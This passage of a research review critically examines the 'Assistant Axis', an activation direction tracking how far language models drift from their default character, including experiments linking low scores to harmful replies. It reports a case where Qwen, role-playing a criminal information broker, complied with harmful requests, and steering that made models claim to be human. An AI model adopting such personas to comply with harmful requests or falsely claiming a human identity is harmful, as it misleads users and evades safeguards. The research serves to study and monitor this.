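Differences between subjects could also explain this result, because the regression pooled all four. An embedding that could only tell coding from therapy would already predict much of the score. Subtracting the previous score removes whatever stays the same throughout a conversation, including its subject, and doing so eliminated most of the predictive power. Repeating the regression on the therapy conversations alone would help show how much individual messages matter.

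The messages fell into recognisable groups. Messages that came before the lowest scores pushed the model to reflect on how it works, asked what its experience was like, asked it to write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Messages that came before the highest scores asked for limited tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions.

In one case study, Qwen began in the role of a criminal information broker. Its score fell when the user asked about its background and rose when the user asked for explanations. After several explanations, the score was back in the default range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had complied with the earlier ones. The score and the behaviour changed together within a single conversation, which the averages don't show. But this is one example, which the researchers selected as an illustration.

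### Low scores and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a low score predicts harmful behaviour. In the first turn, the model answered one of ten questions while playing one of the 275 roles, which gave 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and measured how often the model gave a harmful reply.

Openings that scored further from the Assistant end led to more harmful replies, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The score therefore accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in the rate of harm. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. At the other end, harm depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, but "demon" led to more harmful replies. This fits the name "departure from the default character" better than "harmfulness", since a model can depart from its default harmlessly.

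The 2,750 openings are weaker statistical evidence than 2,750 independent ones would be, because they come in groups of ten that share a role. The comparison is also mainly between roles, so it doesn't show whether a fall in score predicts harm when nobody has assigned the model a role, as in the therapy conversations.

### Steering and role adoption

The researchers tested steering on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept these roles but still call themselves an AI. Each role had four instructions and five questions, such as "What is your name?" A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged who seemed to be speaking in each reply.

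Steering away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen mostly claimed to be human. As a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often claimed nonhuman identities, and Llama claimed human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama switched to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen sometimes did too.

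These results support the claim that the direction affects whether a model keeps its default identity, but the controls are incomplete. Steering along the first principal component had similar effects. The paper reports no steering along random directions at the same strength, so some of the models may have stopped calling themselves an AI because any steering that strong would disrupt them. A person checked the judge that assessed harmful replies and agreed with it on 91.6 per cent of 200 samples, but the paper reports no such check for the judge that assessed identity.

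Lu and colleagues also steered base models, which have no default assistant character, as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the continuations describe more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. "Helpful professional" describes this effect better than "default character". The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the original training text, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

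### Scores of individual replies

The partial role-plays, which Lu and colleagues didn't use to build the direction, offer an easy test of whether it can be called an axis. If the score measures departure from the default, partial role-plays should score between the default replies and the full role-plays. The paper does not report this comparison.

One result suggests that individual scores overlap a good deal. To find a normal range, the researchers examined the scores of 912,000 replies, few of which were default replies. They report that the average default reply was at about the 25th percentile. Taken literally, this means about three quarters of the replies scored as more Assistant-like than the average default reply. But *Social Priors* (2026) reports that the released settings apply limits along a vector that points away from the Assistant, so the percentile may count from the other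 end. In that case, only about one quarter of the replies scored as more Assistant-like.

On either reading, many replies written in other characters score higher than a typical default reply. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a consultant sounds much like the default character and because the model refused the role in some replies. But a single high score isn't enough to conclude that a model is speaking in its default character.

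### Rival names for the axis

The axis might instead run from plain to theatrical style, or from tasks to personal talk, since either interpretation fits many of the same results. In the conversation experiment, these differences mostly occurred alongside departure from the default character. A coding reply is usually plain, focused on a task and in the default character, while a reply about what the model's existence feels like is often none of these.

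Several findings support the stylistic name. The traits at the low end of Qwen's axis include "enigmatic" and "dramatic", while those at the high end include "transparent" and "grounded". Strong steering towards the low end produced theatrical prose even from accountant and judge personas. Yoo and colleagues looked for the words associated with each end of the axis, using a variant of the logit lens that estimates the effect of the later layers instead of skipping them. The words at the Assistant end were about giving assistance, such as "recommendations", and those at the other end were mostly literary terms in Chinese.

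*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B emotional messages from users and had it reply as itself or as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog. They also had it write stories. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguished these settings. One feature was active in only 4.3 per cent of the samples where the model replied as itself, but in at least 97.5 per cent of those for the janitor, the robot and the dog, and in every story. Adding the feature made replies more literary, and subtracting it brought back plain Assistant speech. Steering with it also moved activations along a direction that the researchers had built, like the Assistant Axis, by comparing default prompts with role-play prompts.

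The English teacher is the informative role because its style is close to the Assistant's. The feature was active in only 45 per cent of the English teacher samples. If it tracked role-playing alone, it should have been about as common in those samples as in the dog's.

The same feature also activated in some default conversations, most often when users expressed stress (23 per cent) or anger (16 per cent), and the model then sometimes adopted a theatrical tone or added stage directions. This may help explain why scores on the Assistant Axis were low after users expressed distress. It also suggests that style and character are partly connected inside the model, not just in the researchers' choice of examples. However, Danilov and colleagues studied a smaller, newer Gemma model and examined features related to the axis rather than the published axis itself.

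They also found that the model keeps much of its Assistant character when it plays a role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and for each role, but in at most 2.2 per cent of stories. Because the axis is a difference of means, shared features like this largely cancel out, so a model could lose this part of its default character with little change in its score on the axis.

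The name "task versus personal talk" has less support. It fits the messages that preceded high and low scores, except that requests for a particular authorial voice, which are writing tasks, lowered the score. It fits the base models poorly, because steering them towards the Assistant end made therapist characters more common.

Replies that separate the three differences would test the names directly. The table shows the score that each name predicts.

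| Reply | Default versus role | Plain versus theatrical | Task versus personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human character called Alex fixes some code in plain words | Low | High | High |
| The Assistant, as itself, explains a spreadsheet formula in mystical verse | High | Low | High |
| The Assistant, as itself, consoles a grieving user in plain words | High | High | Low |

A researcher would need many replies of each kind, with blind raters to confirm each reply's character, style and subject. The scores might well depend on more than one of these, and nuisance sensitivity would then measure how much style and subject affect them compared with character.

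Other studies have found behaviours that the axis does not explain. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examined why models accept wrong answers that seem to come from verified sources. In five model families, the direction for authority was nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis (absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.06). Removing the assistant axis had little effect on how often the models accepted the wrong answers, while removing the authority direction reduced that rate by 15 to 53 percentage points in four of the five families. This suggests that the axis does not simply measure how readily a model goes along with what it is told.

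*Social Priors* used further training to give models different expectations of AI users. All four resulting models scored lower on the published Qwen axis than the original, and the one with antisocial expectations scored lowest. The study then capped the drift by raising any score that fell below a set minimum, but this barely changed the behaviour under study. For example, the prosocial model's average transfer went from $5.78 to $5.55. A lower score can therefore be a sign that a model has changed without being the reason for its new behaviour.

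### Default replies in other languages

The phrase "departure from default character" implies that a model has one default character. *Attractor States* describes the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that training never defines the assistant coherently, and that models fill the gaps with patterns from many different texts.

Yoo and colleagues tested a related assumption by building a separate axis for Qwen in each of 31 languages, using translated roles and questions. The other axes' cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Noise alone can't explain the Swahili result. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 and two English runs had 0.969, so if the Swahili and English axes differed only by noise, their similarity would be about √(0.886 × 0.969) = 0.93.

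Some of the difference may come from the translations and the role-playing. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts without a human check, and the model played its roles fully in only 38 per cent of replies in languages rare on the web, compared with 82 per cent in common ones. But the default replies, which involved no role-playing, differed too. Yoo and colleagues scored them on the English axis, and in all 30 other languages the average fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set for normal English replies. Scores were generally lowest in the languages rarest on the web.

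The model may have a less settled default character in those languages, or the language itself may shift the score. Either way, an engineer who used the English minimum would get false alarms, because a typical Swahili reply would count as a departure from the default character even though the model had not left its Swahili default.
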